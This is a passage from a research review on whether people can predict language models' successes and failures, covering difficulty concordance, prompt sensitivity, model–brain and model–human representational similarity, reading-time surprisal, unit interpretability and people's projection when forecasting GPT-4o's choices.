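A simpler way to predict success is to trust a model with easy work and doubt it on hard work. This rule depends on difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model fails more often on items people find hard than on those they find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measured it for 32 models from 2023 or earlier: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The strongest was GPT-4.

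The models did five types of task. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions, and transformed information, for example by rescheduling an agenda. The researchers asked every question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

To measure difficulty, the researchers first had people attempt questions and judge how hard they were. They used the results to choose a measure for each task, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. They then converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" 97.

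Every model became less accurate as difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong in every case except BLOOM on addition. Someone who knows nothing about a model can therefore predict its errors to some extent from how hard people find the question.

However, the models also failed on very simple questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues found hardly any range of questions easy enough for a person to safely stop checking the answers.

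Their measure of concordance is highest for a model that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. Improving can move a model away from this ideal. In an invented example, an older model is right on 90% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, and a newer model is right on 92% and 60%. With equal numbers of each kind, a person who predicts success on easy questions and failure on hard ones will be right about the older model 92.5% of the time. For the newer model, the best rule based on difficulty is always to predict success, which is right only 76% of the time. The newer model is better at both kinds of question, but its successes are harder to predict. If a later model reached 98% and 95%, the accuracy of these predictions would rise again, to 96.5%.

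Falling concordance can therefore be temporary. The errors on easy questions are more worrying than the falling score, because people are least likely to check the answers to those questions.

### Size and post-training

Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question. A model that stops refusing may give more right answers and more wrong ones. Sorting answers this way let the researchers separate those two changes, which an accuracy score combines.

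Among models without post-training, the share of correct answers rose with the amount of computation used in training. The share of wrong answers also rose, because fewer responses avoided the question.

Post-training had a sharper effect. Nine LLaMA-2 and BLOOM models came in versions with and without post-training that had the same size and initial training. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Across all 32 models, the post-trained ones were more often correct and less sensitive to wording, but their successes tracked human difficulty less closely. Larger size didn't reliably make successes track human difficulty more closely either.

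The title's claim that models became "less reliable" depends partly on how one counts the early models' failures. Much of their avoidance was rambling text rather than prudent refusal, and few users would want it back. But users can recognize rambling as a failure more easily than a plausible wrong answer. Models also rarely avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones, so the fact that a model answered was little evidence that it was right. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by penalizing hedged answers. If so, other training choices could reverse it.

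### Whether people notice wrong answers

Poor forecasts would matter less if people could spot errors afterwards. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to judge each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. People seldom did this on easy sums or on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing the letters. In the other tasks, they did it too often to be safe at almost every level of difficulty.

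People also didn't become suspicious enough as questions got harder. They could recognize that a question was difficult and still accept a wrong answer. Most participants weren't experts, and some of the science questions were at graduate level, so specialists checking work in their own field would probably catch more errors. But the result applies to the many people who consult a model because they don't know the answer.

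The way a model presents its answer can make this worse. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, meaning the probabilities they assigned to those answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual explanations had therefore left out some of the information in the models that people need to judge their answers.

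### Newer models on easy questions

The models in these studies are now several generations old, and errors on easy questions have since become much rarer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured these errors more carefully in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by cleaning up 15 older tests of arithmetic, logic, reading and common sense. They gave the questions to several models, inspected every question that any model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. On one set of school arithmetic problems, about three quarters of the models' apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys.

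Nearly every model still made real errors on nearly every test. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" referred to. Most models chose the pen instead of the coffee. But the stronger models failed less often. OpenAI's o1, with its reasoning setting on high, had an average error rate of 0.75%, compared with 2.4% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an error rate of 4.0% with 70 billion parameters and 1.9% with 405 billion. These results contradict any general claim that models don't improve on easy questions as they grow more capable, although o1 and the other models of January 2025 are now outdated.

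Some of the remaining errors followed patterns that people wouldn't predict from the difficulty of the problem. When asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 pupils, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that one can't have a fraction of a bus. Vendrow and colleagues found that the model made this mistake more often when the right answer was prime or had few divisors, though this doesn't make the problem harder for a person. On similar problems with prime answers, it made the mistake 20% of the time.

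### The same request in other words

A person may correctly judge that a model can do a task and still see it fail because of how they phrase the request. Zhou and colleagues describe models that fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but correctly answer "3913 + 92 =". They found that larger and post-trained models were generally less sensitive to wording, though some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings improved results on hard questions but worsened them on easy ones, so a person who settles on a phrasing because it worked on a hard question may get more errors on easy ones.

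Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 newer models on 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They wrote nine variants of each request. Three reworded it, three added a harmless extra condition, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words. A model passed only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants.

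| Model | Original request | Original and three rewordings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |

The drop to 78.4% overstates how sensitive GPT-5 is to wording. Passing ten tests is harder than passing one, and some variants are different tasks, since writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400. The middle column is a fairer measure. It shows how often a model that had handled the original request failed at least one of three rewordings, which was about 6% of the time for GPT-5 and 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this evidence, GPT-5 is considerably more reliable across phrasings.

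However, accuracy and steadiness don't always go together. Among the 26 open models that Dong and colleagues tested, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th on the original requests but 7th when a model had to succeed on all ten versions of a request, so a user comparing only the original scores would have underrated it.

### How people react to surprising failures

People who see a model fail at an easy task ought to conclude that their sense of difficulty is a bad guide to the model. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks do. In the study, 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either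 in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning ten cents for each correct guess.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

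People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams mattered little. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference, because earlier experiments had found that people think less of a system that fails at something easy. Their participants did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more after easy errors. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones.

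The bids were also low and varied little with the evidence. A person who doesn't mind risk and expects a 90% success rate should bid 45 cents, and one who expects 50% should bid 25. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents over that range. This may be partly because participants had to write their own prompts and doubted they could do it as well as the person in the demonstration.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a tool whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike a person's, as long as the pattern is clear. Calculators, for example, are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and everyone knows when to use one. The errors planted in the experiment were also easy to understand, because they all fell at one end of the range. Real models' errors can depend on something as obscure as whether the answer is prime, and the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a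 pattern they couldn't see.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Failures that surprise people may still be predictable. People may be judging difficulty too crudely, since a task can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, long chains of logic or close attention to a lot of text. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with the 2024 study of 32 models, breaks difficulty into 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

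Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to 5 or more, with a description and examples for every level. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five researchers on a sample of the questions.

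The same scales describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. For example, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. A typical problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 91% of the set right. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, often demands level 4 or 5, and the model got 13% right. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only the model's score on one would have badly misjudged its score on the other.

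The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models to forecast whether the model would answer a given question correctly. Each predictor used the question's ratings and an estimate of how easily one could guess the answer to calculate the probability of success. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor assigned a higher probability to the one it got right about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% for kinds of task that the predictor hadn't seen in training, and to 75% for entirely new test collections. A predictor that gave every question the model's average accuracy would score 50%, however good the model was, so high accuracy alone can't inflate the score.

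GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 88%, and the small models were less predictable. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model but not the most predictable. These results don't support the idea that success becomes steadily harder to predict as models improve, at least up to the level of o1.

These results are good evidence against the claim that language models fail at random, but weaker evidence that people can foresee the failures. The predictor learned from thousands of graded answers by the model it was predicting, and ordinary users don't have that data. People can understand the scales but would struggle to apply them by hand. The researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so rating one question on all 18 would take about 11 to 22 minutes. In practice, a person would need software to do the rating, and would then be relying on one model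 to predict another.

The questions were also tidier than most real work, because Zhou and colleagues removed those with doubtful answer keys and those on which two automatic graders disagreed. Few questions were at level 5 or above, where the best models still had a fair chance of success, so the scales need harder questions before they can show where today's much stronger models fail.

### Practice and feedback

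People can learn to predict a model's successes if they see enough of its results. Workers learned to predict Vicki, the program that answered questions about photographs, with feedback on fifty examples, but Vicki was weak and had obvious habits. Participants in the diagram experiment adjusted their bids in the right direction after ten examples, though only slightly. Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer, so we can't tell from their survey how much seeing more answers would help.

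As a model improves, people learn more slowly where it fails, because they see fewer errors. In fifty answers, a model that is right 60% of the time makes about twenty errors, while one that is right 98% of the time makes one on average and has more than a one-in-three chance of making none. A person could use the stronger model for weeks and wrongly conclude that it never fails at this sort of work.

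What people learn about one model may not apply to the next. Vendrow and colleagues found three models that, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Anyone using one of these models for such questions would soon notice. Other models had no trouble with the same questions, so a user who switched to one of them would wrongly distrust its answers and would have to discover its weaknesses from scratch. Showing people a collection of a model's known failures would teach them faster than ordinary use does, but they would trust the model too little unless they also knew how rare those failures are.

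## Whether larger models represent the world more as people do

People often predict each other by assuming that others group things the way they do. Someone who hears that a friend is afraid of wolves can guess how the friend feels about large dogs, because both think of wolves and dogs as similar. If larger AI models grouped things more as people do, they might become easier to predict.

The evidence on whether larger models represent the world more as people do is mixed. Larger language models contain more information that helps predict brain activity, but their next-word predictions match human readers' expectations less well. Image classifiers grew more similar to people and other primates for years, then became less similar as their accuracy kept rising.

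### Comparing similarities

A model turns each word or image into a list of numbers, called a vector, at each of its layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output). The individual numbers seldom mean anything to a person, and vector lengths differ between models, so researchers compare how a model relates items to each other with how people do. *Representational similarity* is the degree to which a model's internal states group and separate items as human judgments or brain activity do.

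One way to measure it is to ask which of three items is the odd one out. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cat, a dog and a candelabra. Suppose a model represents each of them with just two numbers: (4, 3) for the cat, (3, 4) for the dog and (−3, 4) for the candelabra. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

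$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the cat and dog vectors, it is (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96.

| | Dog | Candelabra |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Dog | | 0.28 |

Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the model picks the candelabra as the odd one out because the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. Nearly everyone would make the same choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models' choices with 1.46 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. A model that guessed would agree with people 33% of the time. The best possible score is about 67%, because people disagree with one another about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

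Another way is to compare whole tables of similarities. Suppose people rate the similarity of the cat and dog at 0.90, the dog and candelabra at 0.10, and the cat and candelabra at 0.05. These numbers differ from the model's but put the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the tables is 1. If people's last two ratings were swapped, the correlation would fall to 0.5. Real comparisons use many more pairs. One set of 118 images that Muttenthaler and colleagues used has 6,903.

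### Predicting brain activity

Studies that compare language models with brains often do something different. They record brain activity while people read or listen, and fit an equation that predicts the activity from the model's vector for each word:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted response at one place in the brain, and $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the numbers in the model's vector. Researchers choose $b$ and the weights $w$ to fit part of the recordings, then score the model by the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the rest.

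A model can do well on this test without grouping things as people do. Suppose an image model's vectors mostly reflect the background of a photograph, and only a few of the numbers depend on whether it shows an animal. By cosine similarity, the model would count a photo of a cat on a sofa as similar to one of a lamp on a sofa. The fitted equation could still accurately predict activity in a part of the brain that responds to animals, by giving large weights to those few numbers and little weight to the rest. A high score means that the model contains information also found in the brain, but that information may have little effect on which things the model represents as similar.

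By this test, larger language models do better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* reports that, in brain scans of three people, the correlation rose by about 15% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast show a similar trend. Larger models predicted the activity better up to about 7 billion parameters, where the improvement levelled off, and a 66-billion-parameter model did worse. Differences in training text can't explain the trend, because in one family of models trained on the same text, the 20-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 125-million-parameter one.

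But the fitted equation gives larger models an advantage, because they usually have longer vectors. The smallest GPT-2 model represents each word with 768 numbers, while the 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT uses 9,216. Having more inputs makes it more likely that some combination of them will be useful, even if training contributed nothing to that combination.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published versions from before and after training. An untrained model has random parameters and has learned nothing about language, yet larger untrained models predicted four of five sets of reading times and brain scans better than smaller ones did. Lin and colleagues then subtracted what each untrained model could predict and measured how well its trained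 version predicted the remainder. On four of the five datasets, the contribution from training shrank as the models grew.

This correction may remove too much. Even a random network's vectors differ from word to word, so they carry some information about the text. If a larger untrained network captures more of that information, subtracting its predictions leaves less for the trained version to explain. Lin and colleagues also used only each model's final layer, whereas models usually match brain activity best in their middle layers. When the researchers who used electrode recordings compressed all the vectors to the same length, the scores fell but larger models still did better. So longer vectors seem to exaggerate the trend but don't explain all of it.

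### Everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which received photographs. Each model judged 4.7 million triplets that people had also judged. For each model, the researchers then scored every object on 66 dimensions, adjusting the scores to predict the model's choices as well as possible. Many dimensions had obvious meanings, such as how closely an object is related to animals, food or transport.

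Researchers had already used the same method to find 66 dimensions behind people's choices. Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions closely matched a human one (correlation above 0.4), compared with 31 of GPT-3.5's. People also relied on colours such as red, white and black, but neither model had separate dimensions for these colours. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for headwear and frozen treats, for example.

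This is good evidence that language models can learn many of the distinctions people make, but not that larger models learn more of them. Gemini's advantage may come from being given the photographs. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) similarly found, across about 4,400 word meanings, that models without sensory experience recovered the features of human concepts that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do.

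Du and colleagues also worked out the dimensions from the models' answers, which can resemble people's judgments more than the models' internal vectors do. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, the similarities implied by its answers correlated 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for those calculated from the vectors in its image-processing part.

### Whether models converge

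In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument for growing likeness. They found that as image models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one learns from pictures and the other from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

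Part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike. First, common measures that compare all the similarities at once give unrelated vectors a score above zero, and this baseline rises with the length of the vectors. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs to choose from and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the best match between deeper models will tend to be higher by luck alone. (The electrode researchers also gave each model credit for its best layer, so this may have slightly helped the larger models there too.)

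Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity to expect by chance by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a cat might be paired with the caption for a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on each shuffled set. They then took the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled sets exceed and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

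Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.50 where $\tau$ is 0.40, and a pair of large models scores 0.60 where $\tau$ is 0.52. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.17, so the large models are no more alike than the small ones.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. By one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers saw no systematic rise in similarity with size. Another measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, still had a correlation with ability of about 0.85. More capable language models are therefore more like image models in which items they place close together, such as a cat and a dog, but not in how close they place them or how they arrange the whole collection.

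Later papers dispute how to interpret this difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use near neighbours or the whole collection. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that researchers reached different conclusions because their measures set different standards for counting two representations as the same.

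All of this concerns how models resemble each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, extends the reasoning to people. If models are converging on the real structure of the world, and human brains share that structure, larger models should match brains better. But models could also converge on something people don't share. They learn from much of the same internet text, far more than anyone could read, and may all pick up patterns in it that people never notice.

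### Reading times

Reading experiments suggest that this has happened with words. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, and a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Researchers convert that probability into *surprisal*:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text}).$$

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model's probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisal should be high where people read more slowly.

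Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the reading times of 181 people who read short stories word by word, and the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading times based on simpler facts, such as a word's length and its place in the sentence. In every family, each larger model improved the predictions less than the one before, although the larger models were better at predicting the text.

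The larger models especially underestimated how long people would spend on names, nouns and adjectives. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...". A model that has memorized Elvis's birthplace will give "Tupelo" a high probability as the next word, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many.

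Language models also remember what they have just read far better than people do. When a passage is repeated, large models give the words of the second copy a probability near one, while people predict them much less well. Oh and Linzen call the evidence that memory causes the mismatch preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They recommend experiments that, for example, ask readers whether they already knew a fact and compare their reading times.

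The mismatch is also large for sentences that mislead the reader at first. *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, an article by the US National Science Foundation, describes an experiment with sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Most readers first assume that the hiker discovered a dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part, but the models predicted an increase of at most 29 milliseconds. The models were much better at predicting how long people paused on an unexpected word when people kept reading forward.

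Earlier studies, with weaker models, found that language models matched human reading times better as they got better at predicting words. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, to find where this trend reverses. Most models of a modern size matched reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and less well after that. The reversal seemed to be due mainly to the amount of training text, although a model also had to be a certain size to match people well. Today's models learn from trillions of tokens, far past this point.

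This resembles the argument about the better chess player. A model that predicts text worse than people do can become more human-like by improving, but one that already predicts it better can only become less human-like as it improves. However, the experiments compare what models and readers expect an author to write, and don't test whether people can predict what a model will write. For example, someone who knows that a model has probably memorized Elvis's birthplace could look up the city and correctly predict that the model will answer "Tupelo".

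The decline also appears in brain scans. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used the same 17 models to predict brain activity in 78 people who listened to stories and in a smaller group who read short passages. In both datasets, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity less well. The trend was weaker than for reading times, possibly because brain scans are noisier. When Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across people, the trend was still significant for the stories but not for the passages.

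### Inner layers and final predictions

As models grow larger, their vectors thus predict brain activity better, but their surprisal predicts it worse. One of the passage datasets appears in both kinds of study. The results are compatible because a vector contains much more information than the model's prediction of the next word. An equation fitted to the vectors can use whatever information helps predict brain activity, including grammar and meaning. Surprisal is a single number that depends only on the model's final prediction, and training pushes that prediction to be as accurate as possible, even where people would be wrong.

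Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested whether a model's earlier layers give more human-like predictions than its last layer. A model normally passes each word through all its layers and converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word. They instead converted the vector from an earlier layer directly, skipping the layers after it. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Because this still gives one surprisal value per word, larger models gain no advantage from their longer vectors.

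They did this for 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. The table shows how much surprisal from the earliest and latest layers improved predictions of reading behaviour, averaged over the models. The values are comparable only within a row.

| What people did | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Read stories word by word | 23.6 | 7.1 |
| Read editorials while a camera tracked their eyes | 16.5 | 10.4 |
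| Chose which of two words continued a story | 1.6 | 31.8 |

For ordinary reading, early layers matched people much better than late layers did. Late layers did better when people had to choose between two words, a slower task that requires more attention to the earlier text. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble quick reading because they use less context. These layers' predictions were closer to those of a very simple model that uses only the previous word.

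Larger models generally matched people as well as smaller ones did, or better, when each model was judged by its best layer instead of its last. A larger model has more layers to choose from, so some of this improvement could be luck. But on ordinary reading, in most of the models with over a billion parameters, more than half of the inner layers beat the best last-layer result from any model in the same family, so the finding doesn't depend on a few lucky layers.

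On the task of choosing between two words in a story, however, larger models did worse even at their best layer. In a test on 13 languages, an inner layer usually beat the last one, but larger models still did worse in several languages. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect this is partly because multilingual models process other languages in a form close to English in their middle layers.

Larger language models appear to pass through a stage that resembles human reading, but their later layers add knowledge and context that readers lack. Users see only the final result, so the resemblance is useful to scientists who study reading but much less useful to someone trying to predict what a model will write.

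### Image models

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how accurately image models classified photographs and how often they agreed with people about which image was the odd one out. Agreement depended much more on a model's training data and training task than on its size or architecture, which had essentially no effect. Models trained to match images with captions, or trained on larger and more varied collections of images, agreed with people considerably more than models trained only on the standard ImageNet collection.

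Comparing models by size could easily mislead, because developers often train their largest models on the most data. Larger models may therefore look more human-like because of the data rather than their size. The training task and data can also explain why a model represents some things as people do and not others. The models Muttenthaler and colleagues tested were good at judgments that depended on food or animals and poor at those involving sports or royalty.

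The models' vectors also contained more human-like information than the similarities between those vectors showed. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgments to reweight each model's vectors, without changing the model. Similarities between the reweighted vectors matched people's judgments much more often, including for images not used to learn the weights.

Linsley and colleagues, whose comparison of image regions showed accurate classifiers becoming less like people, report a similar pattern in recordings of cells from a part of the monkey brain that helps recognize objects. As classifiers improved, they predicted the activity of these cells better, until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the variation in the cells' responses. Since then, the best predictions have become worse, even as accuracy has continued to rise.

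A second set of recordings gave the same result across hundreds of classifiers. EVA-02, a 2023 classifier that beats people at labelling the photographs, matched the brain cells only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small classifier from 2019. The method is unlikely to explain the decline, because Linsley and colleagues used fitted equations, which tend to favour larger models. They suspect the same cause as for the image regions. Training classifiers to use the parts of an image that people consider important significantly improved the match with the brain cells too.

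Classifiers trained on more data nevertheless make errors somewhat more like people's. A model can therefore behave more like people while its internal states match brain activity less well.

### Whether people can understand the parts of larger models

Even if a model represents the world as people do, its internal workings might be hard to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with human predictors in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They studied single *units*, the small components of a network that respond to particular patterns in an image. For example, one unit might respond strongly to striped fur and another to wheels.

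For each question, participants saw nine images that made one unit respond strongly and nine that made it respond weakly, and had to work out what the unit responded to. They then predicted which of two new photographs would produce the stronger response. This is forward simulation of a small part of a model instead of its final answer.

More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, an old classifier) to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded responses from people who failed attention checks or took part more than once, which left about 76,000 responses.

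When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data, and they were slightly harder to predict in the newest designs than in GoogLeNet. People did worse with computer-generated images designed to make the unit respond as strongly as possible, and their accuracy with these images seemed to fall as the models became better classifiers. Models whose decisions were more like people's weren't easier to understand either.

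The score of 80% also makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the two photographs in each question were among those that produced the strongest and weakest responses in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, people's accuracy dropped sharply. With the artificial examples, it fell almost to chance. People had often recognized what produced a unit's strongest response without understanding how it responded to other images.

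These results are strong evidence about the nine models tested, because at least 63 people completed the same task for each one. But the largest model was only about 13 times the size of the smallest, and all were tiny by current standards. They were also image classifiers, so the results may not apply to language models.

Single units may also be the wrong parts to study. A network can represent a feature such as striped fur through a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit can contribute to several features. A person who looks at one unit would then see a confusing mixture, even if the features were easy to recognize. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that people scored better than chance, which suggests that single units carry some meaning. Researchers now often try to separate the mixed features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that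 describe a model's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Larger models might have more understandable features even though their single units are no easier to understand.

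## Whether resemblance to people makes a model easier to predict

The hope that larger models will be easier to predict because they are more like people rests on a short argument:

1. Larger models resemble people more closely.
2. People predict other minds by consulting their own.
3. So people predict larger models better.

The second premise is largely true, and people apply the habit to AI as well as to each other. The first premise is doubtful for the models people use. Even a real resemblance helps someone predict a model's answer only if it extends to the question being asked.

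### How people predict other minds

To guess whether a colleague will enjoy a film, people often start by asking whether they would enjoy it themselves. Psychologists call this *projection*. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people projected more onto those who seemed similar to them.

Their own experiments suggest that projection can make people feel that they understand something they understand poorly. Online workers rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The average was 5.4 for the judge and 4.0 for the algorithm. Workers who first had to explain the process in detail gave average ratings of only 3.2 and 3.0, so most of the judge's advantage was illusory. In another experiment, workers were less overconfident about how radiologists read scans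 after listing ways in which they differed from a radiologist. Because workers rated their understanding and made no predictions, the experiments show that perceived likeness raises confidence but not whether it raises accuracy.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured predictions directly, in an experiment preregistered on AsPredicted. Three hundred Americans made nine choices involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choice for a busy user facing the same problems, and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The table shows five of the nine problems.

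| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of 3 times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

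In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In eight of them, the prediction differed from people's choices in the right direction, but by only 8% to 20% of the actual difference. On the 35% bet, it differed in the wrong direction.

Each person's prediction also leaned towards their own choice. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with a simple model, which one can write as

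$$\text{prediction} = M + r\,b + \rho\,(a - M).$$

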